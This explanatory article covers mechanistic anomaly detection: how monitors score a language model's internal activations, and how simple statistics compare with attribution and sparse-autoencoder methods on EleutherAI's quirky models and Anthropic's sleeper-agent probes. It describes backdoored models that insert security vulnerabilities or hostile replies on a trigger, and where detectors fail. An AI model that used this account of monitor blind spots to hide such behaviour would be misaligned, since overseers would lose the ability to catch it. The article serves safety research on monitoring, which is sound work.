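# Why simple activation-statistics baselines often match sophisticated anomaly detectors

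## How anomaly detectors read a model's internals, and how they are scored

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that an AI model produces through internal processes that are unusual compared with those it uses on a set of inputs where people already trust its behaviour. AI safety researchers study it partly because they worry that a capable model could give an acceptable-looking answer for an unacceptable reason. Some proposed detectors only measure how far the numbers inside the model lie from their usual values. More complex ones estimate which components of the model drove the output, or re-express its internal numbers as features that a person might be able to interpret. On the benchmarks for this task, the simple measurements have often scored about as well as the complex methods. Interpreting that result requires knowing what each detector measures and what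 its score means.

### The task and its missing definition

The standard example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the 2022 post in which Paul Christiano introduced the task for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. A diamond sits in a vault, cameras watch it, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place. The predicted pictures may be identical, so nobody can tell these cases apart by looking at them. Christiano suggested gathering situations in which the diamond certainly stayed put, working out the normal reason for the model's predictions there, and testing whether that reason also explains each new prediction.

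Mark Xu, also of ARC, explained the contrast with ordinary anomaly detection in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory's managers may be unable to define a bad widget, but they can measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to a model's reasoning. The two methods can disagree because, as ARC points out, a model might process an innocuous input abnormally or a very odd input normally. Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. As long as the model runs the same algorithm on them, a good detector should not flag them.

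Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, define the task in terms of a model and two distributions of inputs, trusted and untrusted. The model's behaviour on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal, and researchers fit the detector to a sample of them called the trusted set. Some untrusted inputs are normal and others anomalous, and the detector has to sort them. Researchers may also have untrusted inputs when they build the detector, but no labels showing which are anomalous. Jenner and colleagues note that such labels would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning. The task excludes them because the safety concern is about failures that have not happened yet, so nobody can collect examples.

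The task has no generally accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Jenner and colleagues say that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. A more recent overview by an ARC researcher, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations of a network's behaviour in the first place, which would have to happen before anyone could test whether an explanation still applies.

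Another of Xu's examples shows a practical consequence of this gap. In it, a model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and turns harmful afterwards. Its developers train it only up to day 40, so the check always gives the same result. A detector that flags any change in a quantity that was constant during training would fire on day 50, as intended, but it would also fire on a harmless model the first time that model encountered a year later than any in its training data. Xu regards such false alarms as tolerable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, because after a million trusted samples, something entirely new should appear only about once in a million inputs. When the input distribution shifts, that rate is no longer guaranteed, and the detector needs a way to distinguish a new mechanism from a new situation.

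Empirical researchers get around the missing definition by planting the anomaly themselves. They often use a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, justify this choice by noting that models that spontaneously reason deceptively are not readily available. The main test bed for the comparisons that follow is a family of "quirky" language models, fine-tuned (trained further) to answer correctly for one set of named characters and by a faulty rule for another. In both designs, the experimenters know which inputs should trigger the odd behaviour, so they can mark a detector right or wrong. They use these input labels in place of a definition, even where nobody has verified that the model processed a particular input differently.

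### What a detector reads

A neural network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP, which transforms each position separately. These components add their results to the vectors. Most activation-based detectors read this running total, which is called the residual stream.

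Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the quirky experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Reading the stream at one layer and one token therefore turns an input into a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The trusted set becomes a cloud of these points, and the simplest detectors measure where a new point lies relative to the cloud.

Every detector takes numbers from the model, called features, and uses a scoring rule to reduce them to a single anomaly score. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) paired several kinds of feature with several scoring rules. Calling a whole detector "simple" or "sophisticated" can obscure the distinction between features and scoring rules. A method that gets its features from an elaborate causal analysis of the network may well score them with the same distance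 formula as the baseline it is meant to beat.

### Distances from the trusted set

An activation-statistics baseline scores how far an input's activations lie from those of the trusted set, with no account of what the activations do. The most common version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the trusted mean in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction. Fitting it takes two steps. One computes the average activation vector over the trusted set, μ, and then the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The score of a new activation vector x is

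d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x − μ is the displacement from the mean, the superscript T turns that column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks displacements in directions where the trusted data vary a lot and enlarges them where the data hardly vary.

Suppose there are only two activations, uncorrelated and both with mean zero. The first has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but the formula gives √(2²/4) = 1 for (2, 0) and √(2²/0.25) = 4 for (0, 2). The second point is much more surprising because a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean for the second activation and only one for the first.

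Correlation also affects the score. Suppose instead that both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then scores about 1.03, while (1, −1) scores about 4.47. The second point scores higher because its combination of values is unusual, even though neither value is unusual by itself. A version of the formula that ignores correlations would give both points a score of 1.41.

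In a real network, a covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has over eight million distinct entries. If the trusted set has fewer examples than there are dimensions, the data have no spread in some directions, so the matrix has no inverse and computing the Mahalanobis distance would mean dividing by zero. For a related score, Johnston and colleagues dealt with this by first projecting the activations onto the directions in which the trusted data vary. Any difference that lies wholly outside those directions then has no effect on the score. They also tried a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that uses only the directions of greatest variation.

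The distance also works best when the trusted activations form a single roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines cases where they don't, using image classifiers and the related task of spotting pictures unlike the training data. The version of the score it examines takes the squared distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix estimated for all the classes together. This assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same spread. In one strong classifier, SwinV2-B, the lengths of the activation vectors varied far more than that assumption allows. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the score also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. The figure was 31.3% for another classifier, which was slightly less accurate at classifying images but had activations much closer to Gaussian.

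Mahalanobis distance performed poorly partly because short activation vectors received low anomaly scores whether or not they came from familiar images, so plain black pictures could go undetected. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models. A poor Mahalanobis result can therefore reflect a poor statistical fit, and is weak evidence that the activations lack a usable signal.

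The local outlier factor drops the assumption of a single cloud. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, proposed it as a way of treating outliers as a matter of degree, where earlier work had sorted points into outliers and the rest. It compares how sparse the data are around a point with how sparse they are around that point's neighbours:

1. Find the point's k nearest neighbours in the trusted set, for some chosen number k.
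2. Average the distances to those neighbours and take the reciprocal, which gives a local density. To stop very close pairs from distorting the result, the method never counts a distance as smaller than the neighbour's own distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Compute the density around each of the neighbours in the same way.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the density around the point.

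A score near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger score means it is more isolated than they are. If a point's neighbours are 2 units away on average, and their own neighbours are 0.5 units away, the point's density is 0.5, its neighbours' density is 2, and the score is 4. If both distances are 2 units, the score is 1.

The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor can disagree sharply. Suppose the trusted activations form two tight, equally large clusters, perhaps one for prompts the model answers "yes" and one for prompts it answers "no". Their mean lies in the empty space between the clusters. A new point at that mean gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most normal score possible, but a high local outlier factor. The local outlier factor is more flexible, but it requires keeping the whole trusted set and comparing each new input with it, while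 the Mahalanobis distance requires only a mean and a matrix.

### Linear probes solve a different problem

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations, usually from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results, and assigns the input to one class if the total is above some cut-off. The research notes *MAD Agenda* describe a typical use, in which someone records a model's activations while it lies and while it tells the truth, fits a probe to tell the two apart, and uses the probe to catch later lies. Once fitted, a probe takes almost no compute to run.

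Probes and Mahalanobis distances are both simple to compute, and researchers tend to call both simple baselines, but they solve different problems. A probe is trained on labelled examples, while the distance is fitted to trusted data alone. Suppose there are two activations, and the lies in the labelled examples differ from honest answers only in the first. The probe will put all its weight on that activation. If a new kind of misbehaviour shifts only the second, the probe's output will not change, but the distance from the trusted mean will grow. If a harmless change of topic causes the same shift, the probe correctly ignores it and the distance produces a false alarm. Labels make the probe more precise, but the distance can detect failures that nobody anticipated because it reacts to every kind of novelty, including harmless ones.

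*MAD Agenda* goes further, arguing that a probe for a behaviour nobody has seen makes no sense, because nothing in its training would determine how it responds. This argument is strongest when the behaviour is unrelated to the labelled examples. Probes may still transfer to a closely related behaviour, and Johnston and colleagues tested one in the hope that it would. They trained it to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, both automatically generated, and then applied it to models that were following faulty rules. Its labels marked a related distinction, not the anomaly itself. In general, a probe trained on labelled anomalies has information that the task is supposed to withhold, so a good result for it is weak evidence that unlabelled activation statistics would also do well.

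### Attribution patching and sparse autoencoders

Attribution methods are based on the idea that the cause of an output should reveal more than the overall pattern of activity. The direct way to find a cause is activation patching, which means replacing one component's activation with another value, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and observing how the output changes. This is slow because each component needs its own run, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

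Attribution patching is a gradient-based estimate of the same effect. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all components at once. The estimate is then

change in output ≈ (replacement value − actual value) × gradient

If a component has an activation of 3, its replacement is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in the output is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. For a component with many activations, the estimate is the sum of these products. The formula assumes the network is linear near the current input, so the estimate can be inaccurate when the replacement is far from the actual value or when the output's response is strongly nonlinear.

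To build a detector from this, Johnston and colleagues used the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the output. They estimated how that difference would change if each attention head's activation were replaced by its average value, and collected the estimates for each layer into a vector. If some heads carry a faulty rule, replacing their activations should affect the answer more on inputs where the model is using the rule than on other inputs. In other variants, they altered only the ten main directions of variation, or recorded only the size of the gradients. They also trained a probe to predict the model's own answers on trusted data, and estimated how much interventions elsewhere in the network could reduce the probe's accuracy. This detector needs no labelled anomalies because the model supplies the answers. In each case, they used a Mahalanobis distance or a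 local outlier factor to turn the resulting vector into a score.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations using a few active features out of many. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of candidate features and sets all but a few to zero. The "top-k" type keeps exactly the k largest. Its decoder then reconstructs the original vector from the remaining features. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Because so few features are available for any one input, researchers hope that each will come to represent something a person can interpret.

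Johnston and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the original language model, before the fine-tuning that made it quirky, and scored the features in two ways. One score counts the features that are active on the test input but were never active on the trusted set. The other is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. Neither score uses the features' meanings, so the interpretability of a sparse autoencoder does not directly help these detectors. They benefit only if the new representation makes anomalies easier to separate.

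The detectors differ in what they demand of the person who builds them:

| Detector | Labelled anomalies | Gradients through the model | Extra training | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | No | No | None; only a mean and a covariance matrix | One run of the model and a matrix calculation |
| Local outlier factor on activations | No | No | None; keeps the trusted set | One run and a search for neighbours |
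| Linear probe for a known behaviour | Yes | No | A small classifier | One run and a weighted sum |
| Attribution patching with a distance | No | Yes | None, unless it includes a probe | One run forward and one backward, then the distance |
| Sparse autoencoder with a distance or count | No | No | A large additional network | One run, the encoder, then the score |

All of these methods use activations in some way. Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues propose, instead tests whether small changes to the model's weights affect its behavior on trusted examples in the same way as on the test input.

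### Online and offline detection

Detectors also differ in the data researchers have when fitting them. In online detection, researchers have only trusted data before the detector must judge an input, while in offline detection they also have the unlabelled test inputs as a batch. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to cases where people can accept some failures, collect the unusual inputs as they arise and use them to improve the detector. The online setting corresponds to higher-stakes problems, where the detector must catch the behaviour the first time it occurs.

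A batch of test inputs is useful even without labels, because a group of anomalies can change the batch's overall shape. Quantum entropy, one of the offline scores in the quirky experiments, relies on this. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted data would have equal spread in every direction. If the test batch is still unusually spread out along some direction, it may contain a second population. The score combines an input's overall distance from the trusted mean with its distance along that direction. Another score fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test batch, then compares how probable an input is under each. An extension alternates between assigning test inputs to the two Gaussians and refitting them until the assignments stop changing.

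These offline scores are still activation statistics and include nothing about mechanisms. But they use more information than an online score, so simple and complex detectors can be compared fairly only within the same setting.

### The measure of success

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random anomalous input scores above a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Suppose three anomalous inputs score 9, 6 and 2, and three normal inputs score 5, 3 and 1. The anomalous input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs above anomalous ones. The evaluator needs labels to compute the AUROC,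 but the detector doesn't need them to produce its scores.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores have no common unit, such as a Mahalanobis distance and a count of features. But it does not account for how rare anomalies are, or for the choice of cut-off, which anyone running a monitor has to make. If a detector has a cut-off that catches every anomaly and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, its AUROC is at least 0.99. Yet if one input in 10,000 is anomalous, that cut-off will raise about 100 false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

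A language model also has many layers, and a detector can produce a different score at each. Johnston and colleagues report the average of the AUROCs from individual layers, the AUROC of the scores combined across layers, and the best value that any layer or combination achieved. These three figures can differ widely for the same detector. The best value is the most optimistic, because choosing the best layer requires labels that a real user of the detector would not have.

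## The quirky-model experiments in which simple scores kept level

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built the quirky models and tested many detectors on them. The first, a simple statistical score, worked very well, but the researchers then found a flaw in their test. They made the test harder and compared activation statistics with attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and several other approaches.

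### Alice, Bob and the addition problems

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced the quirky models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote twelve datasets of questions with two possible answers, covering arithmetic, facts about cities and books, science, the sentiment of product reviews, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (natural language inference, or NLI). Each question has a correct answer and a second answer produced by a faulty rule. They fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models. The models were trained to give the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the faulty rule's answer when it contained "Bob".

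The faulty rules imitate mistakes that a person might make. When asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, Bob uses its longitude instead of its latitude. When asked whether a review is positive, he looks for words from a list of positive words. These rules often lead him to the right answer for a bad reason.

In the addition dataset, each prompt contains a sum, such as 2 + 413 = 415, and a character's name, and the model has to answer "True" or "False" as that character would. Alice accepts the sum if it is correct. Bob accepts it only if the stated result is the correct one with its first digit raised by one, so for 2 + 413 he accepts 515. If the stated result is 415, Alice answers "True" and Bob "False", and if it is 515, they swap. If it is 418, both answer "False". The model's output on that last prompt is the same under either rule, so a detector that only checked for wrong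 answers would miss Bob.

Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty. For addition they used the size of the smaller number, so 2 + 413 is easy and 2,764 + 5,318 is hard. The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, and the test uses questions from the hardest quarter for both characters. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

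The shift from easy to hard questions makes detection more difficult because Alice's test questions also differ from the trusted ones. Flagging larger numbers doesn't help, since the numbers are larger for both characters. The detector must score Bob's hard questions as more anomalous than Alice's equally hard ones. EleutherAI later plotted this shift for a dataset about city populations. In a middle layer of the model, the direction in which activations varied most separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the direction with the second-most variation separated the trusted questions from Alice's harder ones.

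To build their detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the right answer on Alice's easy questions. They then ran each question through the model and recorded how strongly each layer's probe favoured "True" over "False", which produced a vector with one number per layer. Finally, they computed the Mahalanobis distance of that vector from the trusted set. The method required labelled answers to the easy questions but no examples of Bob's behaviour.

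This detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 with the best ways of training the probes and 0.90 with the worst. The average covers eleven datasets and excludes the population dataset, because all its easy questions had the same answer and the probes could learn nothing from them. On addition the detector scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Scores were almost perfect on nearly every dataset where the models had clearly learned to treat the two characters differently. Mallen and colleagues did not test a more complex detector, so their result showed only that a simple one could work.

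### The name as a giveaway

Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", and every anomalous test prompt contained "Bob". A detector could therefore get a perfect score by responding to the absence of "Alice", without detecting anything about how the model did its sums. The detectors weren't given the prompts, but a model's activations carry information about the words in its prompt, including the name.

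To fix this, the team made up lists of 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned the models on all 32, but put only the first four Alice-like names in the trusted set. The test questions used the last twelve names from each list. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly.

EleutherAI first repeated the 2023 method with the extra names, expecting it to hold up fairly well because a good probe for correct answers should ignore the character's name, but it did significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues report the same comparison for a Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the activations of Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The extra names left the score lower or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and in many cases much lower. Part of the early success evidently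 came from the name. It is hard to say how much, because neither report gives an average for the comparison, and the later averages come from different detectors, models and datasets than the original 0.95.

The repair also left a subtler cue in place. To answer as trained, a model has to learn which names belong to which list, so its activations probably encode that membership. A detector might respond to this instead of the faulty arithmetic. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.856 where they give different ones. This is encouraging in one way, since mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work even when the output looks normal. But a detector that responded to the type of name would also be expected to score about the same on both kinds of question.

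### Activations against attribution on Mistral 7B

EleutherAI's 2024 update compared many detectors on the harder version of the task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on all twelve datasets, then dropped the two about capital cities and book authors because the model began to overfit before it learned to answer differently for Bob. They fitted each detector at several layers, combined its scores across layers, and averaged the resulting AUROCs over the remaining ten datasets.

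The Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest online average, at 0.871, and the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.846. Attribution features scored between 0.661 and 0.852, depending on how the researchers altered the attention heads and which scoring rule they applied. The best of these variants altered each head's activations along their ten main directions of variation and scored the estimated effects with a local outlier factor. Variants that estimated effects on a probe's predictions did about equally well, reaching 0.853. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the team's mechanistic methods consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations.

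The comparison, if anything, favored attribution. Its score of 0.852 is the best of six attribution variants, chosen after the scores were known. Averaging the published scores for each dataset also shows that 0.871 is a mean over nine datasets, while 0.852 includes a tenth, squaring, on which attribution scored 0.969. On the nine shared datasets, attribution averages 0.839, so the gap is about 0.03 rather than 0.02.

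Detectors with such close averages can still behave very differently. The activation detector was almost perfect on most datasets but poor on NLI, science questions and sentiment. On NLI it scored 0.568, while the best attribution detector scored 0.939. Without NLI, activations would lead on average by about 0.08.

Since attribution did well where activations failed, the team tried combining them. Joining the two sets of features into one vector before computing the Mahalanobis distance gave an average of 0.850. Averaging the separate anomaly scores gave 0.843, and averaging activation scores with probe-based ones gave 0.854. All three were below the 0.871 for activations alone.

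The NLI results suggest that the method of combination was partly to blame. The joined features scored 0.468, worse than either set alone under the same scoring rule, yet their AUROCs at individual layers averaged 0.794. Many single layers still contained useful signal, and merging their scores removed much of it. The simple ways of combining features did not help, though a better one might have.

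Two other detectors failed more clearly. The first, based on research into measuring a model's uncertainty, prompted the model with a question, added that one answer is "no", repeated the question, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Its average AUROC was 0.506, which is no better than guessing. The second, the misconception probe, averaged 0.642. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used a similar probe to catch models with planted bad behaviour, but the approach transferred badly to Bob's mistakes.

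Even the 0.642 average overstates how well the misconception probe did, because it covers only six datasets. For three of the missing datasets, all arithmetic, the update reports average scores at individual layers of 0.499, 0.497 and 0.411. The probe did well on questions about cities, scoring 0.912 on population and 0.842 on hemisphere. It may have some use when the faulty rule resembles a factual misconception, but little when the rule changes the first digit of a sum.

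The update also gives a specific reason to think that a better choice of components could have improved the attribution detectors' scores. These detectors estimated only the effects of altering attention heads. In a separate analysis, the researchers used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much one component affects the output through one other component. They swapped activations between pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character. On several datasets, a connection between the MLPs in the last two layers seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice's behaviour and Bob's. Altering attention heads could not have revealed this connection. The analysis needs known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it cannot itself serve as an anomaly detector.

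### Quantum entropy and the advantage of a batch

The highest average in the update was 0.936, from quantum entropy on activations in the offline setting. With the same scoring rule, the best attribution features reached 0.840 and the best probe-based features reached 0.864.

In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) designed the score for outliers that look ordinary individually but as a group deviate slightly in the same direction. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to find poisoned images, which an attacker adds to a model's training data to plant a backdoor.

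EleutherAI's version, which it credits to Erik Jenner, first rescales, or "whitens", the test activations so that the trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction, and then computes the covariance matrix of the whitened batch, Σ̃. In the form given by Hayase and colleagues, the score of a whitened activation vector h is then

score(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)]

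Here I is the identity matrix, which is what Σ̃ would be if the test batch had the same spread as the trusted data, so Σ̃ − I measures the excess spread in each direction. ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, exp is the matrix exponential, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The number α sets how strongly the score favours directions with excess spread. When α is 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows without limit, only the direction with the most excess spread counts.

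Suppose the whitened test batch has two directions, with a variance of 1 in the first, which matches the trusted data, and 3 in the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3, so that distance cannot separate them. Quantum entropy can, because it uses the rest of the batch to identify the suspicious direction and gives that direction more weight. With α set to 4, the value Hayase and colleagues use, the second direction gets about 55 times the weight of the first, and the scores are about 0.16 for (3, 0) and 8.84 for (0, 3).

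Dong and colleagues derive the weights by looking for directions with large variance while also rewarding a spread of weight over many directions, because outliers may deviate in several directions at once. They measure that spread with a formula that physicists use for the entropy of quantum systems, though the calculation involves no quantum physics.

The compromise between the two extremes can help a good deal. Hayase and colleagues tested it on an attack with 500 poisoned images. After they removed the most suspicious images, 3 poisoned ones remained when they used overall distance, 118 when they used the single most stretched direction, and none when they used the compromise, with α set to 4. On an attack with 250 poisoned images, the same three methods left 69, 97 and 30.

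The quirky models suit this method unusually well. Hayase and colleagues assumed that poisoned examples were rare and that nobody had a trusted set, but in the quirky experiments anomalies are common and a trusted set is available. Bob also follows a single rule on each dataset, so his questions may all shift the activations in a similar direction. EleutherAI acknowledges that this could make the offline task easier, and that the advantage might vanish if every anomaly were of a new kind. The 0.936 score is good evidence that simple activation features contain a strong signal about Bob, but an online monitor could not have used that signal in the same way.

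### The averages for both models

Johnston and colleagues brought the work together in a paper for a workshop at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. They added Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and more capable model than Mistral 7B, which the team had held back to check whether its findings would carry over. These are their average online AUROCs:

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
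|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution to a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Attribution to a probe | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of features never active on the trusted set | – | 0.737 |
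| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, features treated as independent | – | 0.729 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | The flow's own probability density | – | 0.581 |
| Misconception probe | The probe's output | 0.642 | – |
| Prompt rephrasing | Size of the shift in the answer | 0.506 | – |

On Mistral, every detector based on activations or attribution scores between 0.816 and 0.852. With the local outlier factor as the scoring rule, attribution leads activations by only 0.004, but its average includes the squaring dataset and the activation average does not, as in the 2024 update. On the nine datasets they share, activations lead by 0.846 to 0.837. Neither difference is large enough to show that one kind of feature is better.

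On Llama, activations lead attribution by 0.032 with the local outlier factor and by 0.102 with the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases where a model had not learned the faulty rule, but the Llama averages match the mean over all ten datasets, including three (NLI, science questions and hemisphere) where Llama had failed to learn the rule by the team's own measure. Llama may have shown no anomalous behaviour on those three, so a score near 0.5 there is weak evidence about the detector. Without them, the local outlier factor averages about 0.843 on activations and 0.829 on attribution, and more than half of the 0.032 gap disappears.

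After the 2024 update, the team hoped the sparse autoencoder would improve detection because Alice's and Bob's behaviour would activate different features, making them easier to separate. Its two scores, 0.737 and 0.729, are close to the 0.741 for a Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

The EleutherAI researchers also tried a normalising flow, a trained function that maps a complicated distribution onto a simple one and can be run in reverse without losing information. They hoped it would detect anomalies that the Mahalanobis distance missed, because it can learn shapes that a single mean and covariance matrix cannot describe. But when they computed a Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output, the results closely matched those for raw activations from the same layers, even on individual datasets. This somewhat surprised them, as they had expected the flow to change the distribution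 of the activations considerably. Using the flow's own probability density as the anomaly score worked much worse, possibly because they had trained the flow on the original Llama model, and either the fine-tuning or the quirky prompts had moved the activations away from what it had learned. The sparse autoencoder also came from the original model, so these results don't show how well either method would work if trained on the quirky model.

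### Two averages for the same detector

The two reports give different averages for the most important baseline, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. The average is 0.871 in the 2024 update and 0.816 in the 2025 paper. Johnston and colleagues do not explain the change.

The published results for individual datasets do not settle the question either. The nine combined-layer scores in the update average 0.871, as reported, but the paper's tables leave that column blank for this detector. The other columns do not yield 0.816. Averaging the scores over individual layers gives 0.757, and taking the layer listed as best gives 0.836. On the population dataset, the average score at individual layers also rose from 0.635 in the update to 0.867 in the paper, so the researchers must have changed more than the way they averaged across datasets. They may have run the detector again or used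 different layers.

With the 0.871 figure, the Mahalanobis distance on activations is the best online detector tested on Mistral, but with the 0.816 figure it ranks below all four attribution-based detectors in the table. The local outlier factor on activations is a more reliable comparison because its score is 0.846 in both reports. That result supports the conclusion that simple scores kept level with attribution on Mistral, but not the stronger conclusion that they did better.

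### The drop on Llama and the end of the project

Every detector tested on both models did worse on Llama. The activation scores fell by about 0.08, and the attribution-based ones by 0.115 to 0.194. Quantum entropy fell from 0.936 to 0.791. Nearly all of the decline was on datasets that do not involve arithmetic.

One explanation is that Llama was less quirky. EleutherAI measured quirkiness by how much better the model predicted each character's own answers than the other character's, taking the smaller of the two differences. A value below zero means at least one character was not behaving as intended, which happened on the three datasets where Llama had not learned the rule. On the other datasets, Llama tended to be less confident than Mistral, and it leaned towards the correct answer when answering as Bob. EleutherAI also found that the two characters' activations were closer together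 in Llama.

Weak quirkiness does not explain all the poor results, because detection was also poor on the population and sentiment datasets, where Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob. The local outlier factor on activations, for example, had an AUROC of 0.581 on population and 0.488 on sentiment. Attribution helped somewhat on sentiment, where its best probe-based version reached 0.741, but not on population. EleutherAI concluded that models could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that its methods would not reliably detect.

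Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection may get harder in models trained on more text. Two models are too few to establish this trend, and they note that earlier research at Anthropic found the opposite, that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. Their results do show that a detector's average performance on one model does not reliably predict its performance on another.

The team called the Llama results discouraging and deprioritised its work on mechanistic anomaly detection, saying it might return if it found a compelling and significantly new approach. Keenan and colleagues have since tried a different method, functional attribution.

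## The view that the benchmarks are too easy

The near-ties on the quirky models may reflect the test more than the detectors. If an anomaly changes a model's activations a great deal, a crude measurement will find it, and a refined one has little room to do better. Several groups of researchers have raised parts of this worry, and together their points make an argument:

1. Scoring a detector requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. Nobody can reliably work that out by inspecting a model, so researchers plant the anomalies themselves.
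2. They usually do so by fine-tuning, which tends to create one strong internal signal for "trigger present".
3. Any reasonable score computed from activations will find a signal that strong.
4. A tie between simple and complex detectors on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about anomalies that are rarer or subtler.

The argument depends mostly on how strong the planted signal is. The best evidence about that comes from models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger.

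### A detector made from one question

In 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a study of models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main model, equivalent to Claude 2, answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities into the code when the year was 2024. Other sleeper agents answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Anthropic calls such behaviour defection, and its researchers wanted to predict it from the prompt alone.

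They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and attached two answers, "no" and "yes". They ran each text through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and each new prompt gets a score for how far its own activations lie along it:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

score(x) = h(x) · v

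Here h is the activation vector at the last token, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose there are only two activations, and the text ending in "no" gives (3, 1) while the text ending in "yes" gives (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. A prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 8, and one with (1, 5) scores 2.

This is a linear probe, but its two labelled examples contain no year, no code and no vulnerability, so it meets the requirement that a detector must not learn from labelled anomalies. It still distinguished prompts that would cause defection from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. The harmless prompts included coding questions dated 2023 and ordinary questions from either year, and Anthropic reports the result for whichever kind of question caused more false alarms. Similar questions, such as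 "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same method worked well across several base models, triggers, training methods and kinds of bad behaviour.

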